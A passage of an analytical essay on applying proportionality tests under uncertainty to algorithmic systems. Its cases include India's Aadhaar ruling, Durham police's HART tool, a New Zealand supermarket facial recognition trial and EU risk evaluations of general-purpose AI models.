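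Gravity and likelihood matter at every stage of the test. They determine how important the aim is, how much evidence judges need that the measure contributes to it, how readily judges should believe that a milder measure would fail, and, in balancing, how large the benefit is.

Judges in other areas of law already consider both how likely a harm is and how serious it would be. A Canadian appeal court held that a utility company was not negligent when it left a 45-foot pole on a pavement, because people could easily see it and walk around it. The same court found that pouring motor oil on an open fire creates a significant risk of severe injury. In Canadian criminal law, the less serious a disease is, the higher the chance of passing it on must be to count as significant. The Supreme Court of Canada treated a chance of between 0.05% and 0.26% as significant for HIV, but endorsed a ruling that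 a chance of 1% to 2.5% was not significant for hepatitis C.

But the judges in the HIV case had studies of how likely transmission was. In *Harper*, nobody could say how likely wealthy groups were to take over an election campaign, which makes a scale that depends on likelihood difficult to use. Friedman and Sangiuliano reply that confidence about one factor can make up for doubt about the other, so judges can tolerate some doubt about the likelihood of an obviously severe harm. They concede that their approach reduces vagueness without removing it. This is still a modest gain. Judges who had to grade the dangers in *Thomson Newspapers* and *Bryan* might still have reached opposite results, but they would have had to explain which grade was different.

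They reject two other remedies. One would make claimants prove that a measure is disproportionate whenever the facts are uncertain. Claimants usually have less money than the government, and they would have to disprove every harm it might fear. The other would strike down a law at the balancing stage only if the harm it did was grossly out of proportion to its benefits. That would change little, since so few Canadian laws fail at that stage alone.

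### Choosing the assumptions in advance

Borja Sánchez Barroso, in *Beyond the Principle of Proportionality*, is more suspicious of deference. Judges often justify it by the government's greater technical knowledge, but he argues that they must first make sure the government has this knowledge, by requiring fuller reasons and better assessments. In the pandemic, many countries relaxed those requirements while their judges deferred more. He prefers the approach of the German judges in the 1994 cannabis case, who reviewed the legislature's medical evidence, updated it, and deferred only after confirming that nobody could remove the uncertainty.

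He also considers a rule, set in advance, for what to assume when experts can't settle a fact. Early in the pandemic, nobody knew whether people without symptoms could spread the virus. If they could, the risk of transmission was very high, and if not, it was low. Under the old maxim *in dubio pro libertate* (when in doubt, favour liberty), authorities would have assumed the low risk, and restrictions on people without symptoms would have failed the proportionality test. Under the precautionary principle, they would have assumed the high risk, and the same restrictions would have passed.

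Friedman and Sangiuliano call this reasoning circular because whoever picks the assumption also picks the result. Sánchez Barroso agrees that the assumption determines the result, but he sees picking it as a political choice that somebody has to make. He would rather have a legislature make that choice openly for a whole sector than have a government or an expert agency make it case by case. A legislated rule would be democratic and consistent, but it would treat well-supported and far-fetched fears alike unless the legislature set a minimum standard of evidence.

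He would add procedural checks whatever the assumption. Before limiting a right, an authority should identify the exact threat and have experts assess it, along with the side effects of acting and of doing nothing. It should then show that it understood their assessment and that its decision is consistent with it. He also suggests a separate principle of temporariness, under which the authority might have to update its data at fixed intervals. Judges can check all of this without settling the scientific question.

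*Epistemic constitutionalism* recommends that judges make clear who has to prove each factual premise in the proportionality test, and to what standard. The broader aim is for more fact-finding in court to improve the exchange between judges and legislatures, as well as public debate about legislation. Judges would still have to decide how high each standard of proof should be. The gravity and likelihood of the harm could help them decide, so this proposal is compatible with the Canadian one.

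### Precaution for and against a fraud detector

Friedman and Sangiuliano and Sánchez Barroso discuss pandemic restrictions and other public measures, not AI. Applying their ideas to an AI system is difficult because the system may both prevent harm and cause it. The benefits office and claimants can therefore both appeal to precaution. The office can argue that without its detector, fraudsters will take money meant for people in need, while claimants can argue that the detector will deprive honest people of payments they can't do without. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made a similar objection to the precautionary principle in general. Protective measures can have harmful side effects, so someone who took precautions against every possible harm could never act.

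On the Canadian scale, the office would get a medium level of deference, since fraud is practically certain to happen but only moderately harmful. If the vendor also sold a tool that flags families in which a child may be in serious danger, judges would defer more to a decision to use it because the harm is much graver, even if they knew no more about how well the tool works. This is a weakness of the scale when a court applies it to AI, because the scale is based on the gravity and likelihood of the harm, while the doubt is often about the tool. A wrong flag also does more damage here than in the fraud case, because social workers may investigate an innocent family or even remove a child. Courts using the scale would consider that damage mainly at the balancing stage, after giving the decision-maker the benefit of the doubt on suitability and necessity.

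Judges could correct for this by considering only the harm the system might prevent. The benefits office could then ask for deference based on the 300 to 600 extra cases of fraud its detector may find, but not on all benefit fraud.

Rules about assumptions also need adjusting because two quantities are uncertain. The next table uses the office's earlier ranges to show how many honest claimants the office would wrongly flag for each extra fraud it finds.

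| | 1,980 wrongful flags | 9,900 wrongful flags |
|---|---|---|
| 600 extra frauds found | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| 300 extra frauds found | 6.6 | 33 |

If the legislature tells the office to take precautions against fraud, the office will assume that it would miss 600 frauds without the detector. This selects the top row but not the column. Suppose the office accepts up to 12 wrongful flags for each extra fraud caught, as in the earlier example. The detector then passes everywhere in the left column and fails everywhere in the right one, so the result depends only on the assumption about wrongful flags. A legislature that adopted a precautionary rule for fraud alone would leave that assumption to the office.

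It is usually better to reduce the doubt before deciding who should benefit from it. The office can narrow both ranges by checking files, and a court that followed the German judges' example in the cannabis case would ask why the office hadn't done so. The usual reasons for deference are also weak here. The office lacks a legislature's democratic standing, and if its managers bought the detector from a vendor, they may understand it little better than the judges do. *Towards a theory of deference in Canadian proportionality jurisprudence* instead bases deference on the rule of law, as a restraint on judges' discretion, but that is a poor reason to trust an estimate the office could have checked.

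A court could openly state the burden and standard of proof for each premise. For suitability, the office might have to show that, more likely than not, flagged files contain more fraud than random ones. For necessity, the claimant might have to name a milder alternative, and the office would then have to show that the alternative finds clearly less fraud. For balancing, the court might assume 9,900 wrongful flags until the office produced good evidence for a lower number. Other judges might divide the burdens differently, but the office would know before launch which tests to run.

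### Aadhaar and the people whose fingerprints fail

India's national identity scheme, Aadhaar, gives each person who enrols a unique number linked to their fingerprints and iris scans. A 2016 statute allowed the government to require Aadhaar identification for subsidised food and other welfare benefits. Typically, an official or shopkeeper scans the person's finger, and a central database checks whether the scan matches the record for that number.

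The Supreme Court of India's *Justice K S Puttaswamy (Retd) & Anr versus Union of India & Ors* (2018) decided a challenge to the Aadhaar biometric identification scheme. Precaution again gave reasons both for and against the scheme. Without reliable identification, people with duplicate or bogus ration cards could take food meant for the poor, but requiring a fingerprint match could leave an entitled person hungry if the match failed.

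The government body that runs Aadhaar gave the judges its national failure rates. Fingerprint authentication had failed for 6.00% of the identity numbers it was tried on (about 37 million of 616 million), and iris scans had failed for 8.54% (about 930,000 of 10.9 million). The body had no state figures because it didn't track where people used the system. It stressed that people whose scans fail need not be refused, since whoever runs the scanner must offer another way to prove identity.

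It also claimed a biometric accuracy of 99.76%. The petitioners argued from this figure that, with more than 1.1 billion people enrolled, even a 0.232% failure rate would affect 2.76 million people.

Justice A. K. Sikri, writing for the majority, upheld the requirement for welfare benefits. In discussing exclusion, he used the 0.232% figure and not the 6%. He replied to the petitioners by suggesting that abandoning Aadhaar would exclude the other 99.76% of beneficiaries. He added that some of the failures may have had nothing to do with welfare, and that the government could remedy the rest. He didn't think a scheme that reached hundreds of millions of people should fall because of an "unproven plea of exclusion".

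The argument about the 99.76% depends on an unrealistic baseline. Indians received rations before Aadhaar, though through a system that lost a good deal to corruption and fraud. Ending the requirement would have returned people to something like that system rather than cutting everyone off. To compare the two systems, the judges needed to know how many entitled people went without food under each.

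The official figures are not enough to answer that question. The 99.76% may measure how well the software matches good scans, while the 6% measures what happened in actual use. The 6% can include impostors whom the system rightly rejected and people who proved their identity in another way, so it is not a rate of exclusion. If all 37 million had been entitled to benefits and the alternative had worked for 95% of them, about 1.85 million would have gone without. If it had worked for 99.5%, about 185,000 would have. The decisive fact was therefore how well the alternative worked. When the petitioners asked about field checks, the body replied that monitoring was up to the ministries and others who used the system.

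A failure rate for scans would not include people who lost their rations without ever reaching a scan. Global Voices' *Despite proven flaws, India's biometric ID scheme was upheld* (2018) reports that an 11-year-old girl starved to death in 2017 after her family lost its food ration. According to an activist quoted there, the family lost it because nobody had linked their ration card to Aadhaar.

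The majority also placed a heavier burden of proof on the petitioners than on the government, without saying so. The petitioners cited studies of people who had lost benefits, and the government disputed the studies. Sikri replied that it would be difficult to strike down an act of parliament on untested material. On necessity, he counted it against the petitioners that they had suggested no milder method, although he also recorded their argument that other methods of identification were available. Yet he accepted, without giving a figure at that point, that Aadhaar had largely curbed duplicate and bogus cards. Ifri's *Questions of Fact* (2018) treats the case as raising questions about shortcomings in the court's judicial review.

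Justice Dhananjaya Chandrachud dissented, writing that constitutional guarantees "cannot be subject to the vicissitudes of technology" (quoted in the Deccan Herald). According to Vasundhara Kamath's summary of the judgment, he considered the denial of social security benefits a violation of human dignity and thought the government should not make Aadhaar mandatory for receiving them. On this view, the exclusion rate hardly matters, because a woman who is refused food has lost her right to it no matter how many other people the system serves.

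This protects people whose problems an average would hide, such as those whose fingerprints have worn away with age and whose scans may fail every month. But taken literally, it would rule out paper documents too, since clerks also turn away people who are entitled to benefits. It is more convincing if read as a rule that a failed scan must never be the reason for a refusal. Sikri, writing for the majority, agreed that nobody entitled to benefits should lose them because of a failed scan, and he suggested that the regulations provide for other proof of identity.

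The judges disagreed over whether to trust the government to make the alternative work. That is hard to do, because if officials readily accept other documents, fraudsters can use them too and Aadhaar prevents less fraud, while strict officials leave more entitled people without benefits. The majority could have kept the requirement on condition that the government regularly count the people it turned away and find out how many were entitled to benefits. The court later dismissed a set of petitions to review the judgment, with Chandrachud dissenting again, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *Aadhaar Review*.

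## Trials and staged deployment

Tests on old files can show how often a fraud detector would have been right, but not what caseworkers will do with its flags or what will happen to the people it flags. To find that out, the benefits office has to use the detector on live claims, but it needs the results to justify that use.

### Experimental proportionality and the Durham tool

*Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) proposes that public authorities should be able to use unproven algorithms for a limited time and under controlled conditions, an approach it calls "experimental proportionality". In effect, judges would temporarily accept that a tool is proportionate even though nobody has yet demonstrated its benefit. The approach would exclude some decisions, such as those affecting the right to life or the fundamentals of a fair trial.

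The proposal comes with a checklist for police forces called ALGO-CARE, after the initials of its eight headings.

| Heading | What the force has to answer |
|---|---|
| Advisory | Does a human officer keep the decision? |
| Lawful | Is the interference necessary and proportionate, and can the force demonstrate an improvement on the current system? |
| Granularity | Are the categories fine enough and the data good enough for the purpose? |
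| Ownership | Who owns the algorithm and the data, and do any contracts restrict evaluation? |
| Challengeable | How will the force audit the tool in use and tell people about it? |
| Accuracy | Can the force justify the false positives and false negatives, and recheck them periodically? |
| Responsible | Is the use fair, transparent and in the public interest? |
| Explainable | Can the force explain how each factor affects the score? |

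The question about the current system is useful because it requires the force to choose a baseline. The proposal includes a time limit, but none of the headings covers when the trial will end or what result would end it, so a force could answer all eight well and still run its tool indefinitely.

The case behind the proposal is HART, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham police began using in 2016. When officers arrested someone, HART forecast whether that person's risk of reoffending was high, moderate or low. People with a moderate forecast could enter the rehabilitation programme, Checkpoint, and avoid prosecution by completing it. People with a high forecast could not. Statisticians at the University of Cambridge built the model with the force, using 34 predictors and about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012. (Two of the four people who wrote the article worked for the force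 and the university, so they knew the tool well but were not outsiders.)

An independent study then compared HART's forecasts for almost 15,000 custody events in 2013 with what those people did over the next two years. HART was right in 62.8% of cases, against the 68.5% its developers had estimated when they built it. Among people who turned out to be high risk, its forecast was correct for only 52.7%, down from 72.6%. That is a poor result, because Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* reports that HART was deliberately designed to overestimate the risk of reoffending. Overestimating can be reasonable if missing a dangerous person is worse than keeping a harmless one out of Checkpoint, and ALGO-CARE calls for forces to justify it. Judging whether it was reasonable here would require knowing what share of the people forecast as high risk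 would not have committed a serious offence, which cannot be worked out from the 62.8% and 52.7% figures.

Durham had custody officers record their own forecast each time they used HART, a step many deployers neglect, so that someone could later compare it with the model's. Officers avoided the extremes, choosing "moderate" 61.4% of the time, and agreed with the model in only 55.5% of cases. The comparison is worth having because, with that much disagreement, either the officers or the model must have been wrong quite often, if not both.

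Fair Trials, which campaigns against predictive policing, found that Durham used HART to assess about 12,200 people between 2016 and 2021. It reports 22,265 assessments, but its figures for the three risk levels, including 3,292 rated high, add up to 22,665. It also cites a later accuracy figure of 53.8% and calls this no better than flipping a coin. That is slightly unfair, since a random choice among three categories would be right a third of the time. But about 54% of HART's forecasts were "moderate", and if outcomes followed the same pattern, an officer who called everybody moderate would have been just as accurate.

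The force said it stopped using HART because of the resources needed to keep refining the model and to meet ethical and legal standards. So the decision was not based on trial results. Five years is a long time for an experiment, yet Fair Trials notes that Durham had not released figures on how many people it charged or sent to Checkpoint after an assessment. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell what difference HART made.

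### Whether *Bridges* rules out experiments

In paragraph 200 of *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*, the Cardiff facial recognition case, the Court of Appeal held that an authority's equality duty is the same whether or not it calls its project a trial. If anything, the judges said, it is "all the more important" to acquire the relevant information before or during a trial. They disagreed with the High Court judges, who thought South Wales Police had taken the right approach for a trial by continuing to review their deployments for possible discrimination.

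This remark is compatible with experimental proportionality, although it sounds like a rejection of it. It concerns the equality duty, not proportionality, and the judges accepted that an authority may gather some of its information during the trial. They ruled out using the trial as an excuse for failing to seek information.

The two positions would conflict if an authority used live deployment to postpone a check that it could have made without involving the public. South Wales Police could have tested the software for bias on volunteers, but they could not have learned that way how many wanted people they would find in Queen Street on a December afternoon. An authority can respect both positions by measuring everything it can before launch and using the trial to measure only what remains.

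HART's use of postcodes was a fault of the first kind. A 2017 study of the tool warned of a feedback loop, in which police pay more attention to certain areas, make more arrests there and then train the next version of the model on those arrests. Anyone with the 2013 data could rerun the validation without postcodes, and without any new arrests, to see how much accuracy is lost.

### Facial recognition in New Zealand supermarkets

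Foodstuffs North Island, a co-operative with about 320 stores, ran a more careful experiment. Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* reports that the co-operative's stores had used facial recognition since at least 2018, but the Deputy Privacy Commissioner found that they had apparently never recorded whether it kept people safe. The Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, recommended a trial and held an inquiry alongside it. According to iStart's *Fighting violence with facial recognition*, his office wanted to see a "practical and statistically significant difference" compared with less intrusive options.

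The trial ran in 25 supermarkets from 8 February to 7 September 2024, with a similar number of control stores. Each store kept its own watchlist of people who had behaved violently or caused other serious harm there, and of their accomplices. Two trained employees had to confirm a match before anyone acted on it. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* reports 225,972,004 scans, including repeat visits, and 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208.

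Staff approached nine people by mistake and asked two of them to leave, according to the company's evaluator, the analytics firm Scarlatti. Whether nine is a lot depends on which total is used to calculate the error rate.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Mistaken approaches per face scanned | 1 in 25 million |
| Mistaken approaches per alert | 1 in 194 |
| Mistaken approaches per person approached (about half of all alerts) | About 1 in 97 |
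| Alerts that staff did not confirm | 31% |

The error rate in British police trials a few years earlier also depended on what the errors were divided by. StatsChat (2019), a statistics blog, describes 42 matches, of which only 8 were confirmed as correct. The police got a tiny error rate by dividing by the number of faces they had scanned. A shopper who wants to know the chance of being wrongly flagged on an ordinary visit needs the first row of the table, while a guard about to approach someone the system has flagged needs the third.

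The count of nine may also be too low. The inquiry report estimates up to 13 failures of the checking procedure, and in another 104 cases the stores' notes don't make clear whether the match was right, whether staff approached the person, or both. In *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, Mary Sagen, an opponent of the technology, adds these together and counts 117 failures. That goes too far, because an incomplete note doesn't mean that someone was misidentified, but the stores can't show that those cases went well either. They also recorded no ethnicity data, although Webster had warned before the trial about errors affecting Māori, Pacific and Asian shoppers, and one of the people wrongly told to leave was a Māori woman who had shown identification.

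### How much violence the supermarkets prevented

Scarlatti estimated that the system had reduced serious harm, such as assaults, verbal abuse and disorderly conduct, by 16%. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024) puts the reduction at around 100 events, roughly half prevented by staff intervention and half by deterrence. An early estimate was 130, and the company's current figure is 115.

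If preventing 100 events was a 16% reduction, the evaluator must have expected about 625 events without the technology and seen about 525. On a rough calculation that treats the events as independent, chance could change such a total by about 50 either way, so a drop of 100 probably wasn't due to chance. The figure of 625 is less certain because it was estimated rather than observed. If the true number was 565, the system prevented only 40 events.

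The trial was meant to compare stores using the technology with control stores. But Sagen reports from the inquiry that the control stores became less keen to send in data, and the trial became a non-random study of how outcomes changed over time. Missing reports from control stores don't necessarily make the technology look better. If those stores recorded fewer of their incidents, the trial stores would look worse by comparison. A comparison over time has other weaknesses, because staff in the trial stores had received extra training, newspapers were writing about the cameras, and a banned shoplifter may have gone to a nearby supermarket instead.

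Consumer NZ found the first estimate implausible for another reason. Foodstuffs had recorded 130 assaults and incidents of abuse across all its stores over an earlier six months, and now claimed to have avoided the same number in just 25 stores. The evaluator counted a wider category of incidents, which may explain the difference, but Foodstuffs refused to say how many incidents it had expected in the trial stores.

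The inquiry nevertheless found that the trial complied with the Privacy Act and accepted that the technology had made "a clear difference" (quoted by interest.co.nz). That seems a fair reading of the evidence on suitability, but the trial is weaker evidence of necessity. The control stores had neither facial recognition nor additional guards, so the trial compared the system with current practice and not with the best alternative.

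Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) considers the alternatives on paper. It lists more security staff, better store layouts, fog cannons, weapon detection and smart cameras, and rejects them because they don't proactively identify previous offenders. Only facial recognition is likely to meet that requirement. If the aim is to have fewer people assaulted at work, a second guard at the door might achieve it without identifying anybody, and a trial could have tested this.

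### What a trial needs to count as evidence

The benefits office can do better, because it can assign claims at random. Suppose it runs the detector on a random fifth of its claims, 20,000, and leaves the other 80,000 to caseworkers alone. If the earlier estimates are right, the office will find 160 frauds in the first group and 240 in the second, which is 60 per 20,000 claims. The detector will then have added 100 frauds to the number found, give or take about 26. Across all of a year's claims, that would be between 370 and 630 more. Because the claims were assigned at random, the office can use the second group to estimate what would have happened in the first without the detector. It needs enough staff for both groups, since a caseworker who spends the day on flagged claims will find fewer frauds elsewhere.

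The same trial produces about 1,150 flags. To estimate a proportion p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, one needs roughly

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

cases. With p at 13.9% and d at two percentage points, n is about 1,150, so checking every flag from the trial would tell the office whether its precision is nearer 12% or 16%. It would reveal nothing about missed frauds, which make up only about two in a thousand of the unflagged files. To establish even that the detector misses somewhere between 100 and 300 frauds a year, the office would have to investigate some 7,200 of those files. It may reasonably decide not to, but then it shouldn't advertise a sensitivity.

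Before the trial starts, the office has to write down what it will count. Otherwise it can see the results and then choose whichever of frauds found, money recovered and claimants deterred looks best, as a supermarket can choose among the rows of the table above. It should also decide how large an improvement would be enough. The word "practical" doesn't specify this, and asking the public doesn't necessarily help. In a survey that Foodstuffs cites, 79% of adults accepted facial recognition in shops even if it reduced harm by less than 1%. In the trial stores, a reduction of that size would have been about six events, which is far too small a change to detect.

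Looking at the results early can raise the chance of finding a difference that isn't there. If the office tests for a difference at five points during the trial and stops the first time the result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, a detector that makes no difference has about a 14% chance of appearing to make one. The office can avoid this by waiting until the end or by requiring stronger evidence at each early look. Stopping for harm needs a more sensitive rule. For example, the office might halt the trial as soon as ten honest claimants have missed a payment, whether or not that number is statistically significant.

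Foodstuffs raised the similarity needed for an alert from 90% to 92.5% partway through the trial, a change that the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced* lists among the safeguards. False matches had by then harmed two people, according to MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *Privacy Commissioner releases findings on facial recognition technology trial* (2025). The change was right for shoppers, but it means that the results combine two versions of the system. A trial planned with such a change in mind would report the results for each version separately.

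Finally, someone other than the deployer has to judge the outcome. Scarlatti was independent in that it was a separate firm, but Foodstuffs paid it, and Sagen points out that the Commissioner's office had proposed the trial and helped design the safeguards. Even if both acted honestly, there is reason to publish the data, because letting outsiders recalculate the estimate of 625 would do more for its credibility than a third official report.

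### New Zealand's rules for trials

New Zealand has since written trials into law. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025* (2025) applied to new systems from 3 November 2025 and to existing ones from 3 August 2026. Before an organisation collects biometric information, such as face scans, it must have a lawful purpose, adopt reasonable safeguards and believe on reasonable grounds that the processing is proportionate. The processing must also be necessary, meaning that it is effective and that no alternative with less privacy risk can reasonably achieve the purpose as effectively. These two requirements cover two of the four questions in the proportionality test.

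An organisation that can't yet show necessity may run a trial and postpone that requirement until the trial ends. The trial may last only as long as its objectives require, up to six months, and the organisation may extend it once, by up to six more months, if it hasn't met those objectives. The organisation should normally tell everyone whose information it collects, clearly, about the trial and its length. An earlier draft of the rules would have let organisations postpone only the proof of effectiveness. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *What's changed?* (2025) explains that businesses said they couldn't compare a system with its alternatives before knowing how well it worked, and the office agreed.

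The organisation can't put off the proportionality assessment until after the trial, however. The law firm Hudson Gavin Martin's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025 introduced to New Zealand* (2025) objects that nobody can weigh a benefit against a privacy risk without knowing how effective the system is. Under the regulator's guidance, the organisation needs an objective basis for believing that, if the trial shows the system to be effective enough, the benefit will outweigh the risk.

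That answer is workable because the organisation must assess the full risk at the start and may assume success only when estimating the benefit. A system that would be too intrusive even if it worked perfectly therefore never gets a trial. Under Alexy's formula, by contrast, the organisation could discount a harm it had not measured. The answer is less helpful for a system that might work moderately well, because the organisation has to choose which degree of success to assume. It could be required to name the smallest benefit that would justify the intrusion, which the trial would then have to demonstrate.

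Under the Code's definition, a trial only has to provide information or evidence about effectiveness. It doesn't need a comparison group or an outside evaluator. A shop that installs cameras for six months and counts the people it catches would be running a trial, but would learn very little about whether the cameras were necessary.

### Exposing people in order to learn

Shoppers and people who live on benefits can't consent to a trial of an AI system in the way that patients normally consent to a drug trial. According to the inquiry report, as quoted by Sagen, only 67% of surveyed customers knew that their supermarket was using facial recognition. Many New Zealand towns have hardly anywhere else to buy food, so a notice at the door is better than nothing but doesn't establish consent from customers whose alternative is to go without groceries.

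Every deployment of an untested system is an experiment, and a proper trial only adds a way of learning from it. This is a good argument against switching a system on everywhere at once, but it doesn't address objections to switching it on at all.

The four questions can also be applied to the trial itself, with knowledge as the aim. A trial that can't produce the knowledge it was set up to gain fails on suitability, however good the system may be, because it exposes people without any benefit. Poor design is therefore a legal defect as well as a scientific one. The trial fails on necessity if the office could learn the same thing while exposing fewer people, or nobody. The office can start by testing the detector on old files, then let it score live claims without showing the results to caseworkers, and check a sample. It needs a trial on a random fifth of the claims only after those steps,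 and it should expand further only if the results at each stage are good.

For the balancing question, the earlier calculation showed that knowing the detector's error rates is worth as much as avoiding 1,575 wrongful flags. A trial on a fifth of the claims would wrongly flag about 990 people, so it would be worth running even without counting the extra frauds it catches. But the people wrongly flagged are not the ones who gain from the knowledge, and some of them could lose a payment they need for rent. The office can reduce this risk by continuing to pay everyone in the trial until a caseworker has checked their file, which costs some money but hardly affects the measurement of precision.

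Such safeguards limit what a trial can show about the permanent system. If the office delays stopping payments during the trial but stops them immediately afterwards, the trial provides little evidence of the harm the permanent system does. Webster's office made this point about the supermarkets, stressing that its finding was specific to the way Foodstuffs ran the trial and depended on the safeguards. A deployer that drops the safeguards can't rely on a finding that depended on them.

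Some experiments shouldn't take place. Oswald and colleagues exclude decisions that touch the fundamentals of a fair trial, but HART influenced whether people faced prosecution, so the boundary is hard to draw. A sensible criterion is whether the authority can undo the harm. It can repay a benefit with interest or apologise to a shopper, but it can't undo a criminal record that someone would have avoided through Checkpoint. Like any other deployment, an experiment also needs a legal basis. An independent report by the Human Rights, Big Data and Technology Project concluded that the London police's implicit legal authority for their facial recognition trials was probably inadequate.

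### How trials become permanent

Foodstuffs announced the end of its trial in September 2024 and left the cameras running in all 25 stores while it waited for the final evaluation, which arrived in December. The cameras were still running when the inquiry reported in June 2025. Foodstuffs' assessment of August 2026, when the Code began to apply to the company, states that the stores intend to carry on.

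The Office of the Privacy Commissioner now advises against the first of these steps. Its *Running a trial under the Code* says that an organisation that needs time to assess its results should stop collecting biometric information until it has them. If the supermarkets really prevented 100 serious events in the trial, switching the system off for three months would have allowed about 45 more to happen. But nobody could be sure of that before the evaluation was finished, and a company that is allowed to continue in the meantime has little reason to hurry. It would be better to schedule the analysis so that the results arrive before the trial ends.

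Success in a trial may not last, either. Foodstuffs estimates that its system had prevented 369 serious incidents by the beginning of July 2026. If 115 of them fell within the seven-month trial, the rate has dropped from about 16 a month during the trial to 11 or 12 since, and the estimated reduction over the whole period is 13%, compared with 16% in the trial. Offenders may have got used to the cameras, or the evaluator's method may have changed. Either way, an assessment that relied on the trial alone would now overstate the benefit.

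A review clause, which requires someone to reassess the system by a set date, is weak protection against this. The Code's own review is due to begin by 3 November 2028, but the Code will stay in force whatever the review finds unless someone amends it. An expiry clause is stronger because the permission lapses unless the deployer obtains a new one, so the deployer has to act and produce the evidence. Without an expiry clause, a claimant who wants the detector switched off has to persuade the office to change its practice, against the wishes of managers who have paid for the software and caseworkers who have organised their work around it.

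An expiry date on a trial only works if whoever decides on renewal can see what happened during the trial. Oswald (2022), in *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI*, suggests that the data ethics committee advising West Midlands Police could be said to practise experimental proportionality. The committee, which she chairs, examined 18 projects in its first year and a half of reviews. But she acknowledges that it relied on the force's own explanations, could not start investigations and had not yet been able to monitor any tool in live use. A committee with these limits can improve a trial before it starts but can't tell when it should end.

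Other deployers may also rely on the result. Biometric Update's *Foodstuffs releases privacy assessment for FRT trial in NZ grocery stores* reports that the separate South Island co-operative cites the North Island trial in arguing that its own is proportionate. The North Island result is good evidence for running a trial, but the South Island stores would need their own results to justify keeping the cameras afterwards, preferably from a trial in which the control stores keep submitting data and some of them hire an extra guard.

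## General-purpose models: how much testing before release

A supermarket can test facial recognition in a few stores and count the shoppers whom staff approach by mistake. The developer of a general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, cannot run a similar trial because customers will use the model for too many different purposes, including writing letters, repairing software and sometimes attacking computer networks. The developer must still decide how much testing is enough before release, and regulators must decide how much they may demand.

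### What changes when a system has no single purpose

The proportionality test was made for public authorities, but the deployer is now usually a company. The retail chain Bunnings had to answer a similar question under data protection law because it collected images of its customers' faces. But a person harmed by a stranger using an AI model usually has no such relationship with the model's developer.

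The aim of releasing a general-purpose model is also open-ended. If a company aims only to provide a useful model, almost any working model serves that aim, and nobody can say whether a milder alternative would serve it equally well. The welfare office avoided the hard questions in the same way when it aimed only to identify high-risk claims.

The people at risk are also hard to identify. The benefits office has a file on everyone its detector flags, but if a criminal uses a general-purpose model to break into a hospital's network, nobody could have listed the affected patients beforehand. The patients may never have heard of the model. They can't challenge its release in advance, and afterwards they may not learn that it was involved.

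Finally, the worst harms are grave, but nobody knows how likely they are. Durham police could compare HART's forecasts with what thousands of people later did, but no similar record exists for disasters that have not happened.

An authority can still ask the four questions about one use of a model, such as summarising benefit claims. Asking them about the release as a whole is much harder. The test is better suited to the narrower decision of which evaluations a regulator may require.

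### Applying the test to the evaluations

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks, which are roughly risks of large-scale harm to the public. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, applies the proportionality test to this requirement. The article grew out of workshops held by the European AI Office, which supervises these providers. Several of the 22 authors work there but write in a personal capacity.

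The roles are reversed compared with *Bridges*. The regulator limits the company's freedom by demanding an evaluation, so the proportionality test protects the company, while the public benefits from the evaluation.

An evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk in question. Mougan and colleagues call this informational value and suggest four criteria for it:

- It should be realistic, reflecting the noisy inputs, incomplete information and human behaviour of the real world.
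- It should be sensitive, which here means able to detect meaningful changes in what models can do. If every new model scores 99%, or every model scores zero, the evaluation can't show that the latest one is more dangerous.
- It should be specific, measuring abilities that matter for the harm. General programming skill is a poor substitute for the steps of an actual attack.
- It should be rigorous, meaning valid, reliable and in line with technical standards.

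These are matters of degree, and the article sets no minimum for any of them. A regulator therefore has more discretion than a judge had over the fraud detector, for which random selection was a natural minimum.

An evaluation fails the necessity test if another one is at least as informative and burdens the company less. The burden includes the cost of developing and running the evaluation, and how far it intrudes on the business, for example by requiring access to sensitive parts of the model. On a plot of all possible evaluations by burden and information gained, those that pass form a curve called the Pareto frontier, along which getting more information always means imposing more burden.

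Many evaluations can therefore be "necessary" at once, each for its own level of effectiveness, because a milder but less effective alternative ordinarily doesn't make a measure unnecessary. Drawing the curve requires a single scale of effectiveness, but one evaluation may be more realistic while another covers more cases. According to the article, measurement won't always settle which is better. When it doesn't, someone has to judge whether the remaining difference matters for the particular model and risk.

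At the balancing stage, the regulator picks a point on the curve. It considers how likely and severe the harm from the model may be, how certain that estimate is, and how large the provider is. It may also give less weight to constraints that the provider created for itself. For example, a company that schedules its launch for the week after training ends has only a weak objection to a two-week evaluation on the grounds that it is too slow. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing risk management work before the final training run, when it is less of a burden.

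### Three cyber evaluations, from cheap to costly

The article gives the example of an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. It compares three existing evaluations. In each, the model works through tasks in a controlled environment.

| Evaluation | What it adds | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Points the model to code in which the testers have planted flaws, so failure is informative | Low; self-contained and cheap to run |
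| BountyBench | Resembles experts' working conditions and covers more of the attack process | Higher; needs several connected systems |
| CyberGym | Tests more, and more varied, flaws from start to finish, with better statistics | Apparently the highest |

Each of the three tests can provide something the other two can't provide as cheaply, so all three are on the frontier. A regulator could begin with HonestCyberEval and require the others only if its results, or other signs, pointed to a higher risk. Testing continues until the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate.

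An example with invented numbers illustrates the reasoning behind these tiers. Suppose one in ten new models is dangerous in the relevant sense. The cheap evaluation is easy, so 99% of the dangerous models succeed at it, but so do half of the harmless ones. A model that fails then has only a 0.2% chance of being dangerous, and the regulator can reasonably stop testing it. A model that succeeds has an 18% chance of being dangerous, which is too high to ignore but doesn't prove that it is.

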